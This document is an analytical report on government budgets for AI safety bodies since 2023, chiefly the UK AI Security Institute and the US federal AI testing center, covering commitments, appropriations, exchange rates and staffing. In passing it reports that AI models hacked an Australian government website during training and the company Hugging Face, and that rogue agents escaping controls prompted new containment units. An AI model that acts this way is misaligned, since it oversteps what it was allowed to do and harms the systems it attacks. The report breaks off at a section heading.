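# Public money for AI safety since 2023, compared with philanthropy and AI investment

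## What counts as public money for AI safety, and how to compare it

Public money for AI safety is government spending on testing advanced AI systems, on research into making them safe, and on the staff who do this work. Governments began to budget for it as a field of its own in 2023. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had brought the technology to a mass public. In the spring of 2023, prominent researchers and company heads signed open letters warning of extreme risks, up to human extinction. That November, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the UK and the US each announced a safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think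 tank CSIS. Governments have since paid for the institutes and for grants to outside researchers, and companies have added free access to models and computing.

Both of the original bodies have changed their names, so this report uses one name for each. "The UK institute" covers the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, the AI Safety Institute that grew out of it, and the AI Security Institute, as it has been called since February 2025. "The US center" covers the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

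### From a pledge to a payment

Journalists and ministers use the word "funding" for very different kinds of sums. Suppose a government announces £100m for AI safety. This is a commitment, a sum announced in advance, often for several years. According to the small print, the money is spread over five years, so the annual figure is £20m. Of this, £8m comes from an existing programme on reliable machine learning, whose researchers move to a new institute and continue the same work. Economists and auditors call this redeployment. Only £12m a year is new. In the first year the institute struggles to hire, and the government spends £15m, a figure known as the outturn. The existing team was in place from the start and accounts for £8m of that, so only £7m goes to new posts.

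A reporter could truthfully write £100m, £20m, £15m, £12m or £7m about this one programme. The smallest figure comes closest to additionality, the part of a sum that pays for work that would not otherwise have happened. Redeployment does not always reduce additionality, though. If the £8m team had moved from image search to testing dangerous capabilities, the government would have funded more safety work without spending more on those people. Whether money is new to the treasury is therefore a separate question from whether it is new to the field, and the second is usually much harder to answer from public accounts.

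American budgets pass through more stages. The president first sends Congress a budget request. Congress may approve, modify or reject it, and may add programmes that were not in the request, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme or caps what Congress may give it, and it normally provides no money. An appropriation gives an agency the legal power to spend in a given year. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress to authorise the US center, CSIS reports. Authorisation would have put the center on a firmer legal footing, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

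After Congress appropriates money, an agency commits it through obligations, such as contracts, grants and salaries, and then settles these with payments called outlays. For fiscal year 2027 (1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027), the president proposed $8,346 billion of new spending authority across the government, of which $6,526 billion, or 78%, would be paid out within the year. The lag depends on what an agency buys. Salaries are paid one to three weeks after the obligation, while payments on a large construction or procurement contract can take several years. Congress has also passed all its regular appropriations bills on time for only three fiscal years since 1977. It usually bridges the gap with stopgap laws that keep agencies running at a set level, so a planned increase may come months into the year it was meant for. In 2025, at the president's proposal, Congress also took back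 $9.4 billion it had already appropriated.

In Britain the Treasury sets departmental spending limits for several years at a time in a spending review, and Parliament then votes the money annually. HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* (2026) gives outturn, which it defines as expenditure actually incurred, up to the financial year 2025–26 and plans from 2026–27 on. British outturn is nearly equivalent to American outlays, except that outturn includes a cost when it arises and outlays include it when the government pays. The difference is small for a body whose main cost is its staff.

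HM Treasury's tables list spending by department and by function, so they don't show a unit as small as the UK institute separately. The science department alone spent £13.4 billion on research and development in 2025–26. To find what an institute cost, a researcher has to check the department's own accounts, parliamentary answers or the institute's statements, and often has to settle for the announced figure. The Treasury also warns against combining tables from different years' editions, because officials reclassify spending between editions, which can make a line appear to grow when spending has not.

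### Safety, security and governance

A spending total depends at least as much on the definition of AI safety as on the choice of budget stage. The narrow definition, which CSIS traces to the declaration governments signed at Bletchley, covers evaluating, preventing and mitigating risks from AI systems at or beyond the current state of the art. Other definitions include less capable systems, and some add ethics and bias. Government funding for an audit of a welfare algorithm, for example, counts only under the wider definitions.

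Security spending protects a state, its infrastructure or its people from attack. It overlaps with safety spending where the danger comes from AI itself, for instance when testers measure whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* quotes the department as saying that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that this focus did not include bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, so its budget belongs in the count under both names.

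Governance spending pays for writing rules, enforcing them and negotiating them with other countries. The line between governance and safety spending is fairly clear for the earliest AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government institutions with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They do research, help develop standards and cooperate with other governments and industry, and safety testing is central to all three. Their whole budgets count as safety spending, even though some of the money pays for meetings and guidance documents. Only the part of a regulator's budget that pays for staff who test models counts. The EU's AI Office both regulates and tests models, so it needs separate treatment.

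A package that the British government announced on 24 October 2026 shows how much these choices matter. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts it at around £600m and describes it as largely aimed at health and security threats from AI. The listed items add up to £621m, excluding an unspecified sum for the National Cyber Security Centre. The totals below use successively wider definitions.

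| What the total includes | Running total |
|---|---|
| Extra money for the UK institute | £120m |
| Plus a biosecurity laboratory (£100m) and countermeasures against pathogens (£65m) | £285m |
| Plus cyber defence for infrastructure and the wider economy (£130m) | £415m |
| Plus robotics investment, research and procurement contracts, economic research, regional AI work, a chip design academy and a prize (£206m) | £621m |
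| Plus model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic (up to £200m) | up to £821m |

The narrowest total is about a fifth of the government's own money in the package, and the widest is nearly seven times the narrowest. This comparison counts cyber and biosecurity money only where it pays for work on risks from AI itself, and lists the rest separately. Under that rule, £120m of the package counts. Few people would call a chip design academy AI safety, but the biosecurity laboratory is a harder case because it will use AI to detect biological threats. If AI makes pathogens easier to design, better detection arguably reduces a risk from AI. Matt Clifford of Anthropic made a related point when he welcomed the laboratory, saying that AI is changing the biological risks people face. But vaccine stockpiles and ordinary disease surveillance would reduce the same risk, and a total that included them would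 no longer measure anything about AI.

LASR (2024), the Laboratory for AI Security Research, is one of the borderline cases. It started with £8.2m from the government's Integrated Security Fund and brings together the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and a company. A minister launched it at a NATO cyber defence conference as part of a contest with hostile states. Some of its work surely concerns dangers that AI creates, but its purpose and funding come from cyber defence, so it goes on the separate list. Counting it as AI safety money would add less than a tenth to the £120m.

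### Capital and operating expenditure

Government and industry spending are also hard to compare because a research budget and a data centre are different kinds of cost. Operating expenditure covers what an organisation uses up, such as salaries, electricity and rented computing. Capital expenditure buys assets that last, in this industry mostly data centres and the chips inside them. A company that pays £1 billion for a data centre with a useful life of five years reports £1 billion of capital expenditure when it buys it, then £200m of depreciation in each of the five years. A safety institute that spends £60m on scientists one year needs another £60m to keep them the next.

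The purposes also differ. A data centre serves paying customers as well as researchers, its owner expects it to earn the money back, and safety testing can run in the same building. The ratio of a company's capital expenditure to an institute's budget therefore gives a sense of how large the industry is relative to the body that examines its products, but it doesn't show what share of the industry's effort goes into safety. It would also be wrong to count all data-centre spending as money spent against safety. An institute's annual running costs are more comparable with a company's operating expenses, which for Anthropic alone came to more than $12 billion last year, according to CNA. A company's spending on its own safety staff and research would be a better comparison still, if companies published it consistently.

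A company records its spending on computing as capital expenditure if it builds its own data centre, but as an operating cost if it rents the same chips from a cloud provider. Adding that rent to the provider's construction costs counts the same computing twice.

The British government follows international statistical standards in recording research and development as capital spending, because knowledge is a lasting asset, as HM Treasury explains. A department's capital budget can therefore include scientists' salaries, and "capital funding" for a research body need not be for buildings or computers. Classifying spending by what it buys is therefore more reliable than going by its budget heading.

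### Rules for the comparison

Figures are annual where the sources allow, with the year stated. When a government has announced a sum for several years, dividing it by the number of years gives only a rough average, because institutes tend to spend less while they are still hiring. If the government has not given a period, the sum is left undivided. The British government's financial year runs from April to March, the US government's runs from October to September, and many companies report by calendar year, so "2026" can mean three different twelve-month periods. This matters little when one figure is fifty times the other, but it could mislead readers comparing two budgets of similar size.

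This report separates announced sums from spent ones and labels each amount as a commitment, request, appropriation or outturn. It also separates public money from private contributions to the same fund. In February 2026, for example, the British government said that more than £27m was available through the Alignment Project, a grant fund the UK institute runs for research into making AI systems act as intended. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* shows that this total included £5.6m from OpenAI, along with support from Microsoft and others. Public money can therefore have made up little more than £21m of it, and some of that may have come from other governments in the coalition.

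Resources in kind, meaning help other than cash, have their own column. The Cabinet Office announced the AI Biosecurity Lab with a figure of "up to £300mn", which combines government funding with company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The government's part is £100m. The companies' part comes as credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Credits cannot pay staff, and they are worth their face value only to someone who would otherwise have paid the list price, which the company sets.

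This report uses one exchange rate per year. The 2026 rate, $1.34 to the pound, comes from press reports that October. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the £120m for the UK institute as $161m, and CNA's rate is the same after rounding. Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg story, equates 100 million with $134m, though the republished copy prints euros where the British government announced pounds. Sums from 2023 to 2025, and sums in euros or other currencies, stay in their original currency unless a source from the same year gives a conversion. A ten per cent error in the rate would change a ratio of 1 to 100 to somewhere between 1 to 90 and 1 to 110, which would not alter any conclusion that depends on it.

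Amounts are not adjusted for inflation. By the Treasury's measure, British prices rose by about 7.6% between 2023–24 and 2025–26, so an institute with the same cash budget in both years could buy roughly 7% less in the second.

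## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute's budget

The UK institute's first funding was the £100m that the British government committed to the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. The institute had a separate allocation for 2025–26, so the £100m probably covered the two previous financial years. That would average £50m a year, though the taskforce will have spent less than that while it was still hiring.

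The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute, allocated it £66m for 2025–26. That was just under 0.5% of DSIT's total research and development budget of £13.9 billion.

### Four years at £60m

In its June 2025 spending review, the government announced £240m for the institute over the next four years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money comes out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding AI in Britain. The yearly split, published on 30 October 2025, gives the institute £60m in each year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025), which is 9% less in cash than its £66m budget for 2025–26. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60m in 2029–30 will buy what about £55m bought in 2025–26, a cut of 16% in real terms.

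The £240m was about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT planned to spend on research over the four years. The institute's budget was the smallest of the nine lines in the department's table, and the only one to fall between 2025–26 and 2026–27 apart from the UK's contribution to EU research programmes. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most of the country's research grants, was to rise from £8.8 billion to nearly £10 billion by 2029–30, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk projects, from £184m to £400m. If the institute's budget had grown at the same rate as UK Research and Innovation's, it would have received about £289m over the four years.

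In a one-line footnote, DSIT explains that the funding reflects planned activity "to maintain current operations". The institute could maintain operations with less cash if part of the £66m paid for one-off costs, or if the department expected it to absorb the difference. One possible one-off cost is the institute's Challenge Fund, a £5m programme of research grants of up to £200,000 each, which Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes. The fund would account for most of the £6m drop if all of it came out of the 2025–26 budget, though that is a guess. Either way, in October 2025 the government was planning to keep the institute roughly the same size while the systems it tests were improving quickly.

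The four-year total of £240m was the sum of four future annual budgets, and it has confused at least one commentator. In September 2026, the Mint column *AI oversight* called the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models, citing the £240m it got in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66m. A reader could easily add the two sums together or assume the institute had already received the £240m. By September 2026, the annual budget had dropped to £60m.

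### The package of October 2026

The government changed course a year later. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, it announced AI measures that included more money for the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. It had also emerged in September that a rogue OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association for British technology companies had already asked for the extra money in its Budget submission, before the October shutdowns.

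The government's own account is HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It lists four items under AI security, worth £415m between them:

| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £120m, "additional" | Testing new AI systems, research, technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100m); surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) |
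| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents that defend British networks, including a £25m challenge fund for companies |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that search infrastructure and the economy for weaknesses |

Only the £120m counts under the narrow definition. The cyber programmes would help defend against hackers who use AI and against rogue AI agents, but they would find and fix weaknesses in the same way whoever was attacking, and they would not show whether a given model is safe to release.

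The biosecurity laboratory will also be separate from the institute. It will be an independent non-profit, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026), so its £100m and its scientists should not appear in the institute's budget or headcount. The model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic go to the laboratory too. The National Cyber Security Centre first announced the Cyber Shield in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The £60m for its first phase was new in October.

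The package also includes £60m for a scheme through which the government buys research from British companies. HM Treasury lists its subjects as health and care, and "AI security, assurance and safe adoption", with no split between them. The £120m therefore excludes the scheme, but it may be slightly too low, because some of the contracts could well pay for safety research.

The other item appeared only on Budget day. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. This cyber spending passes the test for such spending because the danger comes from the AI system itself. It is less clear whether the unit's staff will do anything like testing or research. Working out how an agent escaped its controls is close to the institute's work, but shutting the agent down is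 closer to policing. This report leaves the unit out of its count, which stays at £120m. Including the whole unit would raise the count by a third, to £160m. No other classification decision in the package would noticeably change the total.

### Over how many years?

HM Treasury gives no period for the £120m, and neither does Professional Security's summary of the Budget document or techUK's breakdown of the package. The government often does give one. In the same release, HM Treasury spreads £23m over three years for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and growth, and marks a separate £10m for work on jobs as "per year". Two years earlier, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* gave a five-year period for an extra £50m to the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. The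 £120m is almost certainly a total, since HM Treasury labelled the annual sum in the same release.

The institute's yearly budget then depends on when the £120m arrives. The table adds the money to the October 2025 plan in equal parts, under four assumptions about timing. All amounts are planned cash, in millions of pounds.

| | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
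| Plan before the Budget | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All in 2027–28 | 66 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Two years from April 2027 | 66 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Three years from April 2027 | 66 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Four years from April 2026 | 66 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The three-year version is the most plausible, because it runs to the end of the period for which DSIT has published plans and matches the term that HM Treasury gave the AI Economics Institute. The four-year version would require the institute to spend an extra £30m, half its annual budget, in the five months of 2026–27 that remained after the Budget. The one-year version would triple the budget and then cut it by two-thirds, which seems unlikely for a body that depends on people with other job offers. The government may well increase the sum in steps, with less in 2027–28 and more later, in which case none of the even splits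 will be exactly right.

Under all four versions, the institute would have £360m over the four years to March 2030, an average of £90m a year and 50% more than the government had planned. If the £120m runs beyond 2030, the yearly addition will be smaller. Spread over five years from April 2027, for example, it would add £24m a year, and the institute would have £84m a year from 2027–28 to 2029–30.

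Of the £120m in new money, £37m to £50m makes up for inflation and the cut in the earlier plan, and £70m to £83m pays for growth. The earlier plan gave the institute £240m over the four years to 2029–30. To keep the purchasing power of its £66m over that period, it would have needed about £277m if prices rise by 2% a year, or about £290m if they rise by a little under 4% a year, as British prices did between 2023–24 and 2025–26. Reports of a £120m boost compare the new figure with the plan of October 2025. Compared with the previous year's resources, the increase is roughly a quarter to 30% after inflation.

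The source of the £120m is also unclear. techUK, which had lobbied for the increase, counts the AI security and cyber money as new but says the quantum funding in the same Budget repackages existing money. EconoTimes reports that the government named no cuts elsewhere to pay for the package. Both can be true even if the money comes from the existing science budget. DSIT allocated £55.4 billion of its £58.5 billion in its four-year plan but did not give details of the remaining £3.1 billion. An extra £120m for the institute would be about 4% of that remainder. If it came from there, it would be new money for AI safety but would not increase the total for British research.

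### Planned and actual spending

All the figures so far are plans. The institute's actual spending is much harder to establish, partly because of its legal form. Civil Service World describes it as a directorate of DSIT, which makes it part of the department. More independent government agencies publish their own annual accounts, but a directorate's spending goes into the department's accounts along with everything else.

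The department's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026) came out in July 2026. In its opening statement, Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, says the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, published its first report on trends in frontier AI, signed access agreements with the main developers and grown to more than 100 technical staff. He doesn't say what any of this cost. The £66m is therefore still the best available figure for 2025–26, though it is a budget rather than actual spending.

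In October 2025 DSIT warned that its published budget figures would not necessarily match actual spending. It said it would move money between financial years when projects ran late, and from programmes that underspent to those that were doing well. If the institute hires more slowly than planned, DSIT can carry the unspent money forward or reallocate it, and if the institute does well, DSIT can give it more than planned without announcing the increase.

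Estimates, the documents in which departments ask Parliament for money, do not fill the gap very well. Departments submit a Main Estimate near the start of the financial year and a Supplementary Estimate towards the end, which adjusts the budgets. Each comes with a memorandum on the largest changes, and the institute's budget is small compared with those. In its memorandum for 2026–27, DSIT reported that its capital budget, which includes research, had risen by £722.9m. The office for quantum technology alone gained £223.5m, nearly as much in one year as the institute was due to receive in four. The institute's £6m cut was less than 1% of the overall change.

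The Treasury's warning against combining tables also applies to plans and estimates, which can disagree without either being wrong. In DSIT's plan of October 2025, the Office for Life Sciences gets £135m more in 2026–27 than the year before. In the memorandum, its capital budget rises by £241.7m. The plan covers only research, not the office's support for manufacturing, and the memorandum measures the rise from the revised budgets at the end of 2025–26. These two factors probably explain much of the £107m difference.

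Departments can also receive less than ministers announce. Ministers promised £42m for the AI Exemplars, a group of projects to use AI in public services. The memorandum on DSIT's Supplementary Estimate for 2025–26, published by the UK Parliament, gives the amount as £40.54m. The difference is due to the Barnett formula, which gives Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland a share when the government spends more on matters they run themselves. The same proportion would take about £4m off the institute's £120m, but the deduction may not apply because testing frontier models is a job for the UK government.

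The £66m comes from a table of research and development budgets, so it may also leave out some costs. If DSIT pays for the institute's offices, lawyers and payroll staff from its general administration budget, as departments usually do for their directorates, the full cost is somewhat higher. These extra costs are unlikely to be large compared with the uncertainty over the £120m.

*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, published in Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026, refers to a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The government had dropped "Digital" from that ministry's name in 2023, when it created DSIT, so ministers appear to have moved responsibilities around again. If the institute moves too, its budget will shift from one department's tables to another's, making the record even harder to follow. A written question from an MP, asking for the institute's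 actual spending in each year since 2023 and the period the £120m covers, would settle most of the uncertainty.

### Staff, pay and everything else

DSIT's plan lists a single budget figure for the institute each year and does not divide it into salaries, computing, contracts and grants. Mian's figure of more than 100 technical staff excludes the people the institute needs to manage projects, negotiate with companies and work with other governments. He does not give a total headcount or pay levels.

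Technical salaries probably take up less than half of the £66m budget. Divided among 100 technical staff, the budget comes to £660,000 each, far more than any of them is likely to cost. If a technical employee costs £150,000 to £200,000 a year including pension and employer's taxes, 100 of them cost £15m to £20m, or 23% to 30% of the budget. That pay would be generous for the civil service and modest for an AI company. Even 150 people at the higher figure would cost £30m, less than half the budget. The rest, probably well over £30m, has to cover other staff, computing, outside contractors and grants. Technical salaries would take up most of the budget only if the pay assumption were too low by a factor of two or three.

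How fast the institute can use the £120m depends partly on the split between staff and computing. An extra £40m a year, spent in the same proportions as the 2025–26 budget, could support about 60 more technical staff. If the institute spent all of it on technical salaries at the assumed rates, it could hire 200 to 260, at least tripling the current team. Hiring that many people would take years, but the institute could sign a computing contract in months. High actual spending in 2027–28 would therefore not show that the institute had many more researchers, and low spending might mean only that recruitment was slow.

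The institute may have some staff and computing, such as free computing time on national supercomputers, that don't appear in its budget. Mian mentions a department-wide exchange programme that brings in outside experts and a new unit that recruits AI specialists for the government.

The institute also depends on access to AI models, which its budget cannot buy. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the US from using such models. During the block, the British government was still paying the institute's staff, and £60m a year bought less testing of the newest systems than it otherwise would have.

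In the same speech, Narayan gave the institute the added task of helping the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry develop ways to contain AI agents that get out of control. HM Treasury describes the £120m as covering technical standards as well as testing. The October 2025 plan paid only for current operations, so some of the new money will probably go on these added duties, leaving less than the £70m to £83m of real growth for testing more models or testing them more thoroughly.

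## The United States: the federal AI testing center's budget

The US center has had $10m a year since Congress first funded it. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that researches measurement methods and helps industry write technical standards. The UK institute's £60m for 2026–27 is about $80m, eight times the US center's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) gives the ratio as almost six, probably because it doesn't convert pounds to dollars.

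### Three years at $10m

The center received its first $10m in fiscal 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It received the same amount in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If American prices rose by 3% a year, the third $10m bought about 6% less than the first. The center has been renamed twice since fiscal 2024, but neither change came with new money.

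Congress issued a statement with the fiscal 2026 spending law on how agencies should use the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes it as giving NIST "no less than $55,000,000" for its AI work and "up to $10,000,000" of that for the center. Because the $10m was only a maximum, NIST could have given the center $6m and still followed the instruction. The money also came late, because President Trump did not sign the law until 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

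The other $45m or so of NIST's AI budget pays for guidelines, benchmarks and research on how to measure the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. Some of this work would count as safety research under a broad definition, but much of it would be useful to any company that buys or sells AI. The narrow count therefore includes only the center's $10m, and the $45m goes on the separate list.

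In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51.0m for AI and committed $38.2m of it to salaries, contracts and grants, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It planned to commit $70.0m in 2026, $14m more than that year's appropriation, by drawing on leftover money. The AI programme was short of staff rather than money, with 81 posts in 2025 but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. NIST's tables don't separate the center from the rest of the programme, so the center may well have used its whole $10m.

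### The request for fiscal 2027

In spring 2026 the president asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $27m, the only programme increase in his request for NIST. He proposed cutting the agency's quantum research by $29.5m, its biotechnology work by $20.4m and its basic measurement science by $52.9m, and ending a $175m programme that advises small manufacturers.

NIST would spend about $11m of the center's extra $16m on rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems, to find their capabilities, weaknesses and any threat to national security. The other $5m would go to research and to publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, with the stated aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The testing would cover cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models. Most of this fits the narrow definition of safety spending, although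 comparing American models with Chinese ones also serves trade policy.

Official documents give different figures for both the center's existing budget and the requested total. Congress gave the center up to $10m, but the budget submission puts its existing base at $11m and the total request at $27m. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June 2026 slide presentation by the agency's budget and policy directors, shows a rise from $11.0m to $28.0m.

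An inflation adjustment probably explains both differences. NIST's AI budget was $56.0m in 2026. NIST added $0.947m to cover higher costs and requested another $16.053m, for a total of exactly $73.0m. If NIST assigned the whole adjustment to the center, the center's base would be $10.947m, which rounds to $11m, and its total request would be exactly $27.0m. The slides would then have counted the adjustment twice, once in the $11.0m and again in the $17.0m rise.

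Another possibility is that the center already had $11m, because NIST spent $1m more on AI in 2026 than the $55m floor required and may have given that $1m to the center. NIST doesn't say which explanation is right. The inflation explanation matches the totals to the nearest thousand dollars, but it implies that the center would get the whole adjustment, which it would hardly need with less than a fifth of the AI budget. Either way, the request is for roughly two and a half times the center's current budget.

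### Congress and the stopgap

The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill on 13 May 2026, by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's research $725m, excluding money for local projects. That is $119m less than in 2026 (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*) and about $4m less than the president asked for.

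The Senate's version came six months later, in a draft by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, roughly $250 million more than the request.

These figures are totals for the whole agency, so they do not show how much of the center's increase either chamber has accepted. The House total is almost the same as the president's, so it has room for the increase only if the House also follows his other spending choices. To protect the quantum or measurement laboratories, the House would have to take money from something else, possibly the center. The Senate could fund the increase without making that trade-off.

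Neither bill had become law by the end of November. None of the 12 annual spending bills had, and the House had passed only three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The government was running on a stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September and which expires on 11 December 2026. When The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) appeared on 3 December, Congress had still not agreed on a replacement.

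Another stopgap funding bill is the most likely outcome. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* calls one apparently inevitable. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Appropriations Committee, expects it to last until February or March. The White House has suggested an end date of 31 March. Congress can exempt particular programmes from a stopgap's budget freeze, but the exemption requests that have drawn attention are for missile defence, submarines and the space programme.

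Without its own exception to the stopgap funding, the center would have received about $5m by 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. If Congress then approved the full $27m, NIST would have to spend the remaining $22m in six months, more than four times the center's usual rate, or carry some of it into the following year, as it did with its AI budget in 2025. But NIST can't safely hire permanent staff based only on a budget request, so a stopgap until spring probably delays the center's growth by at least half a year.

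### Local projects in the same budget

NIST's total appropriation rose from $1,157m to $1,847m in fiscal 2026, but almost all of the increase was for projects that members of Congress had chosen for their own states and districts. Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement* lists some of these projects, including a cancer center at the University of Kansas and a research building at the University of Kentucky. NIST passes this money on, and the projects need not involve measurement or AI.

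The table combines figures from the June slides and from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of March 2026. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year and stage | NIST's research | Local projects | NIST in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, appropriation | 857.2 | 303.0 | 1,460.0 |
| 2025, appropriation | 857.2 | 0 | 1,157.0 |
| 2026, request | 707.2 | 0 | 831.9 |
| 2026, appropriation | 843.9 | 663.2 | 1,847.1 |
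| 2027, request | 729.2 | 0 | 854.0 |
| 2027, House committee bill | 725.4 | 274.6 | 1,299.8 |

In 2026 Congress spent $663.2m on local projects, about 66 times the center's $10m. The center received about 0.5% of the agency's total. The increase the president wants for the center in 2027 would equal about 2.4% of the 2026 spending on local projects.

Congress provided $663m for local projects in the same year that it cut NIST's own research by $13m and left the center at $10m. This weakens the argument that the center's budget is small because no money was available. It doesn't show that the projects took money from the center, because members of Congress ask for them individually, the president requested none, and without them Congress could spend the money on anything in the same bill or not at all.

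For 2026, Congress provided $844m for NIST's research, more than the $707m the president had requested. For 2027, however, the president has requested far more for the center than Congress has ever given it.

### Bills to write the center into law

The center currently exists by administrative decision, and two bills in Congress would write it into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* includes it in a set of AI bills. The committee approved the act unanimously in June 2026. It would authorise $20m a year for the center, twice the current budget but less than the $27m that the president requested for 2027. The authorisation would not itself provide any money.

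Obernolte himself thinks $20m is too little. At a hearing in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, he said the center would need closer to $100m a year. He had already offered an amendment for that sum in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it.

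The committee added to the center's duties but left the bill's $20m for the center unchanged. According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, members voted to have the center assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. They also adopted amendments on standards for AI agents and on research into explaining how models work.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced a related bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026. It would make the center permanent and widen the government's authority to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version got through committee in 2024 but went no further. The 2026 act and the bill it relates to will both lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will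 then control both chambers, and given Lofgren's position, the proposal for $100m could well return.

### Staff and pay

The center probably has between 20 and 50 people, though NIST doesn't list its staff separately. NIST's whole AI programme, which includes the center, had 93 posts in fiscal 2026. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many people as the center. In its 2027 request, NIST plans 34 new posts for $16m, and at that rate $10m would support about 21.

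The 34 new posts would roughly double the center's staff, or more than double it. They include ten research and evaluation scientists, four research engineers and two specialists in offensive hacking. The top salary is $169,279, and NIST assumes that an average of a quarter of the posts will be vacant during the first year. Salaries and benefits would take about $5.1m of the $16m, a little under a third. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, equipment and utilities, and the same money would presumably have to cover the center's computing.

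Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that people able to do this testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the center to bring them in for "tours of duty", limited periods in government, and said that this would take money. But NIST's request would pay for more posts on the normal government scale, not higher salaries. The Senate bill's hiring provisions might help recruitment as much as the extra millions would.

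The center also may not be able to hire fast enough to use $100m soon. If it spent that sum in the proportions of the 2027 request, it would need more than 200 posts, over twice as many as NIST's whole AI programme has now. Like the UK institute, it could buy computing sooner than it could hire staff.

### The White House takes a hand

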